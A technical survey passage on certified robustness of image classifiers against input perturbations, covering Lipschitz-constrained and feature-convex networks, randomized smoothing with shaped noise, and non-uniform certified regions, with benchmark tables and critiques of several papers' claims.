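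Using a separate constant for each scale recovers most of the loss. No unit switches within 0.625C, so the margin falls at a rate of at most 0.2 up to that scale and at most 1.6 beyond it. The total drop at scale t ≥ 0.625 is then at most 0.125 + 1.6(t − 0.625), which certifies scales up to 1.17. But finding where the rate changes requires bounding the individual units again.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard version for the l2 norm, in which the constant is the supremum of the gradient's length. That constant bounds both how fast the function can rise and how fast it can fall. This makes no difference for a symmetric C, but for an asymmetric one it can make the certified scale much smaller than the true critical scale. In the earlier example of the asymmetric box and the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), the margin can fall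 by at most 0.5 per unit of gauge but rise by 1.3. A two-sided constant would have to be 1.3, which certifies a scale of 0.77 when the true critical scale is 2.

### Networks with a small constant by design

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers and activation functions gives an upper bound, but it can be far too large, as it was for the five networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 1 because together they leave every input unchanged. The bound is also looser when the constants used for activation functions are larger than necessary. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, while some earlier work used 1, which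 is sound but multiplies the bound by four for every sigmoid layer.

Lipschitz-by-design networks avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. They usually do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve its Euclidean length. These matrices don't shrink the differences between inputs that the network needs for a large margin. ReLU shrinks some of those differences because it maps all negative numbers to zero, so designers prefer activations that sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values.

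If the score vector has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because moving the score vector by a distance a can change the difference between two scores by up to √2·a. Given L, computing the certificate takes one forward pass through the network.

The difficulty lies in keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, write each matrix as

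W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are linearly independent. This W is always a reflection, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust V freely. For convolutions, they apply the formula to each spatial frequency separately.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the orthogonal matrices directly. Each step multiplies W by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), and such an exponential is always orthogonal. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's series usually suffice. Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly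 flips its sign, so their network has no learned convolutions. Instead, it shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

Standard transformers do not fit this scheme. Brau and colleagues explain that an ordinary attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because its weights depend on the input.

### Why most designs use the l2 norm

Orthogonal matrices, which preserve l2 length, form a large, smooth family that can be searched during training. For the l1 and l-infinity norms, the only square matrices that preserve length are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs, which leaves almost nothing to learn.

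One design for l-infinity uses units that output the l-infinity distance between their input and a learned point w. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation changes this distance by at most its l-infinity norm. Similarly, for a symmetric C with a finite gauge, a first layer could use units that output γ(x − w). Because γ is subadditive, a perturbation d would change each output by at most γ(d). But such networks can be hard to train. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) trained an l-infinity distance network to tell cats from dogs. The network did not do significantly better than guessing.

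An l2 constant also gives a certificate for any other bounded C, though the certified scale can be smaller than the one from C's own gauge constant. Let R be the largest Euclidean length of any perturbation in C. Then ‖d‖₂ ≤ R·γ(d), so an l2 constant of L₂ implies a gauge constant of at most R·L₂. In the running example, the longest gradient has length 2 and R is about 1.50, so the bound on the gauge constant is 3.01. This gives a certified scale of 0.33, compared with 0.625 from the box's own constant. Dividing each feature by its allowance before computing the l2 constant raises the scale from 0.33 to 0.47.

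The loss grows with the dimension, since R is √n·ε for an l-infinity ball of radius ε in n dimensions. A certified l2 radius of 36/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image therefore implies an l-infinity radius of 0.65/255, less than one step of brightness. A developer can avoid this loss for an ellipsoid by building a network that takes as input the coordinates in which the ellipsoid is a ball, and that has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1 in those coordinates. The network then gives certificates for the ellipsoid directly.

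### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report. The last three columns show certified accuracy at the stated l2 radii. Generated images are synthetic training examples from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal convolutions (2021) | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
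| Lai and colleagues | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, smaller | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, larger | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Lai and colleagues, with generated images | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, with generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra data helped more than the newer architecture did. For the 68-million-parameter networks in the table, certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 12 percentage points higher with generated images. Without generated images, the larger of Hu and colleagues' two networks did better than the smaller one on unperturbed images but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

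Hu and colleagues' largest ImageNet network, with two billion parameters, classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. They describe this as a gain of about 3 points over earlier work, but that holds only against models trained without generated images. Lai and colleagues' network, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% when trained with generated images. At radius 1, a version of Hu and colleagues' network trained for that radius reached 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier model. The earlier model had only 51 million parameters, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from size.

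These figures are only as reliable as the constants behind them. The power method, a popular way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal audit that found exploitable errors of this general kind in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius produced more errors than the certificates allowed. They add that Hu and colleagues train with low-precision arithmetic, which makes the constant depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

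### Convex margins

A convex margin never falls below its tangent plane at x, so applying the formula for linear classifiers to that plane gives a sound lower bound on the critical scale, m(x)/σ(−g), where g is the gradient at x. If the margin has a kink at x, g can be any subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the margin at x and never rises above it. Unlike a bound from a Lipschitz constant, this one needs the slope only at x, and it works for any bounded C without modification.

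Exchanging the roles of the two classes in the running example shows the difference that convexity makes. Let the margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1,

with the same input (1, 0) and the same box. The margin at x is again 1, and the tangent plane is 1 + 2d1, which reaches zero at scale 5. This time the estimate is exactly right, because at d = (−0.5, 0) both units output 0.5 and the classes tie. In the original, concave version, the tangent plane also gave 5, four times the true critical scale.

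A ReLU network is convex in its input if every weight after the first layer is non-negative. The sums in the first layer are linear, and applying ReLU to them gives convex functions. Each later layer adds convex functions with non-negative weights, which gives another convex function, and ReLU preserves this convexity because it is convex and never decreases. Each layer may also receive the original input through weights of any sign, since adding a linear function preserves convexity.

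Pfrommer and colleagues put a fixed feature map φ in front of such a network, because a convex function of the raw input is often too restrictive. For colour images they use φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ contains the average value of each colour channel. Their certified radius for a norm is the margin divided by the product of the Lipschitz constant of φ and the dual norm of the gradient with respect to the features. For this φ, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2 for l1, √2 for l2 and 1 for l-infinity.

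For a general box, one can bound the drop directly. A change of d_i in the input changes the first copy of feature i by d_i and the second by at most |d_i|. If the gradient has entries u_i and v_i for the two copies, the margin drops by at most

the sum over i of max( b_i(|v_i| − u_i), a_i(|v_i| + u_i) )

when d_i ranges from −a_i to b_i. For an l-infinity ball this equals Pfrommer and colleagues' bound, and for other boxes it makes use of the asymmetry.

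### Why only one class gets a certificate

With two classes, the margin of one class is the negative of the other's. If one is convex, the other is concave, so its tangent plane gives an upper bound, but a certificate needs a lower bound. Both can be convex only if the classifier is linear. A feature-convex network therefore certifies inputs of one "sensitive" class and gives no guarantee for the other.

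This suits many security problems. Spammers want their messages to pass as legitimate, but nobody tries to make a legitimate message look like spam. Raising the score of the sensitive class by a constant enlarges all its certified radii, but also causes more inputs of the other class to be misclassified. Before comparing methods, Pfrommer and colleagues chose the constant so that both classes had equal accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

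Without a feature map, the inputs assigned to the other class form a convex set. High-dimensional data can satisfy this restriction surprisingly easily. Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set could be reconstructed as a weighted average of the dog images, and no dog image as a weighted average of the cat images. Some convex ReLU network must therefore classify all these training images correctly. The one they trained without a feature map reached a training accuracy of only 73.4%, so the training method, rather than convexity, seems to limit accuracy. A perfect fit to the training set would not guarantee good accuracy on new images.

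They tested the method on four two-class problems: the digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs, and one family of malware whose files are encoded as 512 by 512 images. For l1 perturbations, the certified radii matched or exceeded those of all other methods, and for malware they were about a hundred times larger than those from random smoothing. For l2 and l-infinity perturbations, the radii were comparable to those of specialised methods but not the best. As an image gains pixels, the largest entry of the gradient, which the l1 bound divides by, tends to shrink, while the sum of the entries, which the l-infinity bound divides by, tends to grow.

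Certification took 1.6 to 3 milliseconds per input, compared with between 2 seconds and almost 2 minutes for random smoothing. α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius on a smaller network. Each pixel in the malware images represents one byte, so an l1 radius of r covers any change to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering a few unrelated instructions can alter many bytes without changing what the program does.

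### Random smoothing

Random smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which assigns to an input x the class that the base classifier is most likely to return for x plus random noise. In practice, this class is estimated by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of x and taking the most frequent answer.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every coordinate, independently, and the base classifier returns the correct class with probability p > 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every perturbation with

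‖d‖₂ < s·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given p, moving the input by d reduces the probability of a correct answer most if the base classifier is correct on exactly one side of a plane perpendicular to d. For the probability at x to be p, the plane must lie s·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input towards the plane by ‖d‖₂ reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂/s), which stays above 1/2 until the input reaches the plane. Since such a base classifier can exist, no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

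Random smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1/s for any base classifier. Φ⁻¹(p) is positive exactly when p exceeds 1/2, so it can serve as the margin, and dividing it by 1/s gives the radius above.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit estimated from samples. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) use 64 noisy copies of the input to pick the class and 100,000 more to estimate its probability, allowing a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all 100,000 predictions agree, the limit on p is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8 times s.

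The guarantee is therefore statistical. In a test of 10,000 images, a failure probability of 0.001 allows up to ten wrong certificates on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a system that runs the base classifier once per input gets no protection. A running system can only approximate the smoothed classifier by voting over finitely many samples, and an unlucky set of samples can give the wrong answer even within the certified radius.

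### Ellipsoids by a change of variables

Gaussian noise with a different covariance matrix S certifies an ellipsoid. Let A be the square root of S, so that the noise is Az for a vector z of independent standard normal variables. Write the input as x = Au and treat the base classifier as a function of u. Adding Az to x is the same as adding z to u, so the l2 result applies to u with s = 1. A perturbation d moves u by A⁻¹d, which has length √(dᵀS⁻¹d). The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer whenever

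√(dᵀS⁻¹d) < Φ⁻¹(p).

If C is the ellipsoid with matrix Σ and radius r, noise with S = Σ certifies every scale below Φ⁻¹(p)/r. If S is singular, the same argument covers perturbations in the subspace of the noise. For any other bounded C, the bound on the scale is Φ⁻¹(p) divided by the largest value of √(dᵀS⁻¹d) over d in C.

If the noise in the running example is independent across the two coordinates, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.75 (half the box's limits), the base classifier is correct with probability 0.992, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.42. At the corners of the box, √(dᵀS⁻¹d) is 2.83, so the certified scale is 0.85. This is larger than the 0.625 from the Lipschitz constant, but it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier.

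More noise increases s but usually lowers p, and with too much noise the base classifier can no longer classify its inputs correctly. Developers therefore normally train the base classifier on noisy inputs.

### Wulff crystals

Noise need not be Gaussian, and Yang and colleagues study which distribution is best for a given set C. The answer is easiest to see when the noise is uniform over a region K of area 1 in the plane. When the attacker moves the input by a small vector v, the region moves too, and the probability of an error can rise by at most the area of the moved region that lies outside K. That area is approximately the length of v times the width of K measured perpendicular to v. The best K minimizes the largest value of this product over all v in C.

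The table gives the worst product for attackers limited to l1 and l-infinity balls of radius 1. A smaller number is better.

| Shape of the noise region (area 1) | l1 attacker | l-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The certified radius is (p − 1/2) divided by the number in the table. If p = 0.9, square noise certifies an l1 radius of 0.40 and diamond noise only 0.28. Against either attacker, noise with the same shape as C gives the smallest certified radius of the three choices.

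The best shape is the Wulff crystal of C, which George Wulff described in 1901 as the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. If C is a polytope, its Wulff crystal is, up to scale, the Minkowski sum of the line segments from the origin to the corners of C. This sum is a square for the l1 ball, whose corners lie on the axes, and a diamond for the l-infinity ball, whose corners lie on the diagonals. For the box in the running example, it is a rhombus with corners at (±0.1, 0) and (0, ±1.5), up to scale. The Wulff crystal of an l2 ball is also an l2 ball.

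This optimality is narrow. For uniform noise, the theorem compares only regions of equal volume and considers only infinitely small perturbations. It also requires C to be symmetric about the origin and to have corners that linear symmetries of C can exchange, so it covers boxes centred on zero but not asymmetric ones. For other distributions, the result covers only inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, with p just above 1/2. The result also does not account for how well a network can learn to classify under each kind of noise.

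Against l1 perturbations of radius 1, smoothing with uniform noise on a cube gave a certified accuracy of 59% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. The best earlier method used Laplace noise and gave 39% and 40%. Further experiments suggested that most of the gain came from higher accuracy under cubic noise, and less from larger radii for the same p. The accuracy advantage was absent in fully connected networks and largest in a modern convolutional one. Against l2 perturbations, none of the alternatives that Yang and colleagues tried did better than Gaussian noise.

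### Limits in high dimension

For l-infinity, the Wulff crystal in n dimensions is the sum of 2ⁿ segments, and sampling from it is hard. A ball approximates it well, so round noise such as the Gaussian is close to the best choice. Yang and colleagues prove that little better is possible. They consider all smoothing methods that meet two conditions:

- If the correct class has a probability of at least 1/2 plus some fixed amount at x, it keeps a probability of at least 1/2 everywhere within a radius ε.
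- For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different probabilities under the noise.

The second condition rules out noise so strong that all inputs look alike. Under these conditions, the lp radius ε is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and n^(1/p − 1/2). This limit does not depend on the dimension for l1 and l2, but it shrinks like 1/√n for l-infinity. An image with 150,528 values has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so its l-infinity limit is seven times smaller.

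The general theorem covers every norm and depends on the cotype constant, which compares the length of a randomly signed sum of vectors with the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If n perturbations each change a different pixel by 1, their signed sum always has l-infinity length 1, while the square root of the sum of their squared lengths is √n, and this mismatch produces the 1/√n.

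Dividing the l2 radius from Gaussian noise by √n is enough to reach the limit up to a constant factor. The same conversion applies to Lipschitz-margin detectors. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names random smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for l2 and notes that earlier work derived its l-infinity guarantees from l2 guarantees using norm inequalities.

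The theorem still applies if the noise differs from input to input, so optimising the noise for each image does not remove the limit. A certificate can do better only if it uses more than the probability p. Yang and colleagues cite one method that measures many further statistics of the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower. They prove the theorem for two classes. Current methods for several classes compare only the two most likely ones, so the limit applies to them too, but a method that used all the classes together might avoid it.

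## Choosing the shape of the certified set and comparing certificates

So far, the defender has fixed the perturbation set C in advance, and the certificate shows whether C is safe or how far it can grow. Several methods instead search for the largest set they can certify for each input, usually measuring size by volume.

For boxes centred on the input, the search chooses half-widths e_1, …, e_n, one per feature, to

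maximise log e_1 + … + log e_n subject to b(e) > 0,

where b(e) is a lower bound on the margin over all d with |d_i| ≤ e_i. The sum is the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. Measuring a feature in different units only adds another constant, so the best box does not depend on the units. The best cube does.

### The largest box in the running example

At x = (1, 0), the margin is the smallest of 3, 2 − d1 − d2, 2 − d1 + d2 and 1 − 2d1. Over a box with half-widths e1 and e2, it stays positive exactly when e1 < 0.5 and e1 + e2 < 2. For a given e1, the box's area, 4·e1·e2, approaches 4·e1(2 − e1) as e2 approaches 2 − e1, and this limit grows as e1 increases to 0.5. The largest box therefore has half-widths 0.5 and 1.5 and area 3, while the largest square has half-width 0.5 and area 1. Both areas are limits because the two classes tie at d1 = 0.5 in each box, so algorithms require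 a small positive margin and certify slightly smaller boxes.

A verifier that has only a lower bound on the margin certifies a smaller box, possibly with a different shape. With s = e1 + e2, the triangle relaxation certifies boxes with s ≥ 1 when e1 < s(2 − s)/(1 + s), and interval bounds certify boxes with s < 0.5.

| Bound on the margin | Best half-widths | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 and 1.50 | 3.00 |
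| Triangle relaxation | 0.35 and 1.06 | 1.47 |
| Intervals | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interval bound, 1 − 2(e1 + e2), weights the two features equally, so its best box is a square. The shape found by a search that uses a loose bound may therefore reflect the bound more than the network.

For a linear classifier with n features, weights w and margin m, a box with half-widths e_i is certified if Σ|w_i|·e_i < m. In the box with the largest volume, each feature uses an equal share of the margin, so e_i = m/(n|w_i|). The geometric mean of these half-widths exceeds the half-width of the largest certified cube by a factor equal to the arithmetic mean of the |w_i| divided by their geometric mean. The two boxes are the same if all the weights have equal magnitude. If one weight is close to zero, the largest box is extremely long in that direction.

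### Non-uniform boxes for networks

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, solve this problem for feedforward networks. Their algorithm repeats the first three steps below and finishes with the fourth:

1. Compute limits for every unit by intervals and by back-substitution, and keep the tighter limit each time. Neither method is always better.
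2. Subtract each rival's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest possible score. The difference must exceed a small constant.
3. Adjust the half-widths by gradient descent on an augmented Lagrangian, which combines the volume objective with a penalty for breaking the condition in step 2.
4. If the final box still breaks the condition, multiply all half-widths by 0.99 until it holds.

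Soundness depends only on the last check, so a poor optimiser gives a small box but never a false certificate. Step 2 bounds the two scores separately, which can make the bound looser, as in the linear case with several classes.

The table gives their results for networks with three hidden layers. Each layer has 300 units for MNIST and 1,024 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the figures are averages over test images.

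| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Half-width, uniform | Geometric mean, non-uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.0 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.9 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 90.4 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 88.4 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 84.3 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
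| SVHN | adversarial | 78.2 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Adversarial training increased the ratio on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer pixels. This fits the linear formula, in which near-zero weights make the box long. On one MNIST image, some half-widths reached 0.4, four times the attack radius used in training. For a network that distinguishes 1s from 7s, the box was narrowest around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has.

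The certified box with the largest volume cannot be wider than the largest certified cube in every feature, since it would then contain a larger cube. At least one feature is therefore no wider than in the cube, and others may be narrower. Liu and colleagues also propose rotating the box in future work. For a linear classifier, a rotated box could extend without limit parallel to the decision boundary, so maximizing its volume would have no solution unless valid inputs were bounded.

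### Different limits for increases and decreases

A box centred on the input must stop growing in both directions when it meets an error in one. Li, Ji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, the classifier changes its answer at 0.5, and the input to certify is 0.3. The largest interval centred on 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 0.5, but an interval that need not be centred can run from 0 to 0.5.

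Their method, Amoeba, lets feature i fall by a_i and rise by b_i, and maximises the sum of log(a_i + b_i). It uses interval bounds, which apply directly to convolutional layers. It then uses an augmented Lagrangian with a final shrinking step like that of Liu and colleagues. They tested it on 2,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. For one Fashion-MNIST network with ordinary training, the geometric mean of the widths was 1.41 times that of the uniform box and 1.33 times that of the symmetric non-uniform box.

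Li and colleagues convert the first figure into a volume ratio of 1.41^784, or about 10^117. The ratio is this large mostly because each image has 784 pixels. They call the extra running time over the uniform method negligible. It rose from 1.26 to 1.51 seconds on a small MNIST network, and from 2.63 to 4.79 seconds on their slowest network, for SVHN.

The objective can also produce a box that gives no protection against some attacks. In the running example, lowering x1 never reduces the margin below its value at x, so an asymmetric box can extend in that direction without limit unless inputs have a valid range. If x1 can fall by at most 1, the largest box allows x1 to rise by 0.5 and x2 to move by 1.5 either way, giving an area of 4.5. If x1 can instead fall by 3, the largest box has an area of 12 and allows x2 to move by 2 either way, but it does not protect against even the smallest increase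 in x1.

The two groups disagree about whether one shape could serve for all inputs. Liu and colleagues compared the half-widths for different MNIST images and found average cosine similarities of 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the shape depends almost entirely on the network. Li and colleagues object that the cosine depends mostly on the widest features, whereas the pixels that matter have narrow limits. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must move to match another. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, the average distance between two images' boxes was 0.057, more than the 0.045 between images of different digits, even though the average cosine was 0.92. Their objection seems right to me for convolutional networks, so a shape found on a few images may not suit the rest.

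### Ellipsoids under random smoothing

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s_i in feature i, random smoothing certifies an ellipsoid with semi-axes r·s_i, where r grows with the probability of the correct class. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, choose the s_i separately for each input. They measure the volume by a "proxy radius", which is r times the geometric mean of the s_i, and solve

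maximise the proxy radius, subject to r·(smallest s_i) ≥ r_iso,

where r_iso is the best radius from noise that is equal in all features. The constraint matters because it makes the ellipsoid contain the earlier method's ball. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's, and they use volume to measure the gain.

In practice, they solve a relaxed version, starting from the equal-noise solution and taking 100 optimisation steps with 100 noise samples per step. They certified all CIFAR-10 test images and 500 from ImageNet. The table gives average radii, counting misclassified images as zero. The first two rows use networks trained on Gaussian noise, and the last uses uniform noise against l1 perturbations.

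| Dataset and norm | Same noise for all inputs | Equal noise, chosen per input | ANCER, radius | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, l1 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

In the last row, the proxy radius doubled while the l1 radius hardly changed. Almost all of the gain was in directions that an l1 attacker does not need to use.

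The relaxed optimisation does not always preserve the ball. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with a different method, MACER, ANCER certified 34% of images at an l2 radius of 1, compared with 40% for equal noise chosen per input. Certification took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 1.6, and 147 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 109.5.

### When the noise depends on the input

Choosing a box after seeing the input is harmless for a deterministic verifier, because the network stays the same. Under randomized smoothing, the noise is part of the classifier, so a certificate computed with the noise chosen for x does not apply to the prediction at x + d if the system chooses different noise there.

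Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show how little the noise may vary. Let s0 be the standard deviation at x and s1 a smaller one at x + d. If p is the probability of the correct class at x and n is the dimension, no certificate from p alone can cover x + d when

s1/s0 < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p)/n)).

A slightly sharper version of this limit, for p = 0.999, gives thresholds of 0.908 for MNIST, 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, a 1% reduction therefore rules out a certificate, even if d is almost zero.

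The reason is that the length of a Gaussian noise vector barely varies in high dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation of this length is about 1.3% of its mean. A base classifier could therefore infer the noise level from the distance between the noisy image and x, and classify correctly at one level and wrongly at the other. The certificate has to account for such a classifier.

Several methods keep the guarantee valid, but each has a drawback. Súkeník and colleagues let the noise vary very slowly and account for the change in the proof. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this did not notably improve certified accuracy over constant noise.

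A second option is to keep the noise level constant throughout the certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the usual certificate then holds. The designer can make the noise level piecewise constant, or use a deterministic verifier to prove that it is constant near x. Either way, the region must stop where the noise level might change, and using a verifier adds another verification problem.

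ANCER instead uses a memory, following earlier work by Alfarra and others. It stores each certified region with its answer and gives that answer to any later input that falls inside the region. The time per input grows linearly with the number of stored regions, and the answers can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In their reported results, Eiras and colleagues let the system abstain whenever two regions overlap, and they recommend the method for offline use. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) objects that storing all earlier test inputs may limit the practical relevance of the evaluation. For example, if an attacker's altered input arrives before the original, the memory holds no region that could protect it.

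### Noise fixed at the clean input

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* presents UCAN, which uses neural networks to generate the mean and standard deviations of the noise. The generator and classifier are trained together with a loss that favors accuracy under noise and either a larger minimum standard deviation, to increase the radius, or a larger average one, to increase the volume. UCAN performs best when the noise is fitted to each input. On CIFAR-10, this version certified 77% of images at an l2 radius of 1 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in the comparison reached 23%.

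The paper argues that no memory is needed because the noise depends only on the clean input x and stays the same for every perturbed version of x. This proof applies to a classifier whose noise is fixed at x. But a deployed system receives x + d without knowing x, and the paper's own prediction algorithm generates new noise for each input.

In an extreme case, the generator could use a fragile classifier h to choose a mean that moves x onto a standard image of the class h(x), such as a typical 7. If the mean is held fixed at the value chosen for x, every perturbed input lands near that image, and the certified radius is large. But the running system recomputes the mean for each input, so a tiny change that fools h moves the input to the wrong standard image. The theorem does not cover this running system, which is the one an attacker faces. Nothing suggests that UCAN's generator behaves exactly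 like this extreme case, although the paper reports that it produces large mean offsets. Until someone certifies the system that recomputes its noise for each input, these figures are not comparable with those of a fixed smoothed classifier.

UCAN also has versions that avoid the problem by using the same noise for every input. Fitting the noise to a dataset improved the certified volume considerably but the radius only modestly. A noise pattern chosen in advance increased the radius slightly at best and reduced it on CIFAR-10.

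The comparison with ANCER also needs care, because UCAN's table lists ANCER's MACER-trained result, 34% at a radius of 1. With the networks in the table above, ANCER reached 53%, which is the baseline that matches UCAN's stated improvement of 45.3%. At a radius of 0.25, the same ANCER networks certified 85% of images, slightly more than UCAN's 83%.

### Does the certificate cover the attacker's set?

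Suppose a method certifies a set K, while the attacker can use any perturbation in C. The certificate is enough if K contains C, which means that σ_C(g) ≤ σ_K(g) for every g. More generally, it covers tC for every t up to

the infimum of σ_K(g)/σ_C(g) over all g with σ_C(g) > 0.

The largest scale t for which tC fits inside K equals 1 divided by the largest value of K's gauge on C. For two centred boxes, it is the smallest ratio of K's half-width to C's across the coordinates. If K is a polytope with inequalities a_k·d ≤ b_k, then C fits inside K when σ_C(a_k) ≤ b_k for every k, where σ_C(a_k) is the largest value of a_k·d over d in C. If C is the convex hull of listed points, the largest value of K's gauge on C is its largest value at those points. A box inside a tilted ellipsoid is harder, because the test maximises a convex quadratic function over the box, which is NP-hard in general.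 An upper bound on that maximum still gives a valid, though possibly smaller, scale.

A larger volume does not guarantee that a certified set passes this test. The running example's C has half-widths 0.1 and 1.5 and an area of 0.6. The largest box that the triangle relaxation certifies has an area of 1.47 but extends only 1.06 along the second feature, so it covers C only up to scale 0.71. Applying the same relaxation directly to C certifies it up to a scale of about 1.14. Requiring the box to contain C changes the best half-widths to 0.19 and 1.5 and reduces the area to 1.16. This requirement plays the same role as the ball in ANCER's constraint, and a defender who knows C should include it.

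In high dimension, the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose C allows each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image to change by 0.01, while K allows 3,071 of them to change by 0.0101 and the last by only 0.001. K has nearly two trillion times the volume of C, but it covers C only up to scale 0.1. The geometric mean of the half-widths doesn't reflect this poor coverage either, since it is 0.9% larger for K.

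The share of images "certified at proxy radius 1" is therefore not a certified accuracy against any single attacker. Computing that accuracy requires fixing C, finding the largest scale at which C fits inside each correctly classified image's certified region, and counting the images for which this scale is at least 1.

### Other things to check

The confidence level of a smoothing certificate applies to a single test. If someone tries 20 noise shapes on an input, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and reports the largest region, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong may be as high as 0.02. Choosing the shape on one batch of noise samples and certifying it on a fresh batch avoids this increase.

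A large certified region may come with lower accuracy. On SVHN, adversarial training made the non-uniform box almost four times as wide but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 84.3% to 78.2%. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the extreme case of a smoothed classifier that is certified everywhere but useless, because it gives every input the same class with probability 0.75.

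Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, construct a case where standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They use the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed on inputs with a fixed number of brightness levels, and it gave very similar certificates to the unsound method on the image classifiers they tested. The flaw therefore seems to matter mainly when someone builds a model to exploit it, but the repair takes so little computation that there is little reason to omit it.

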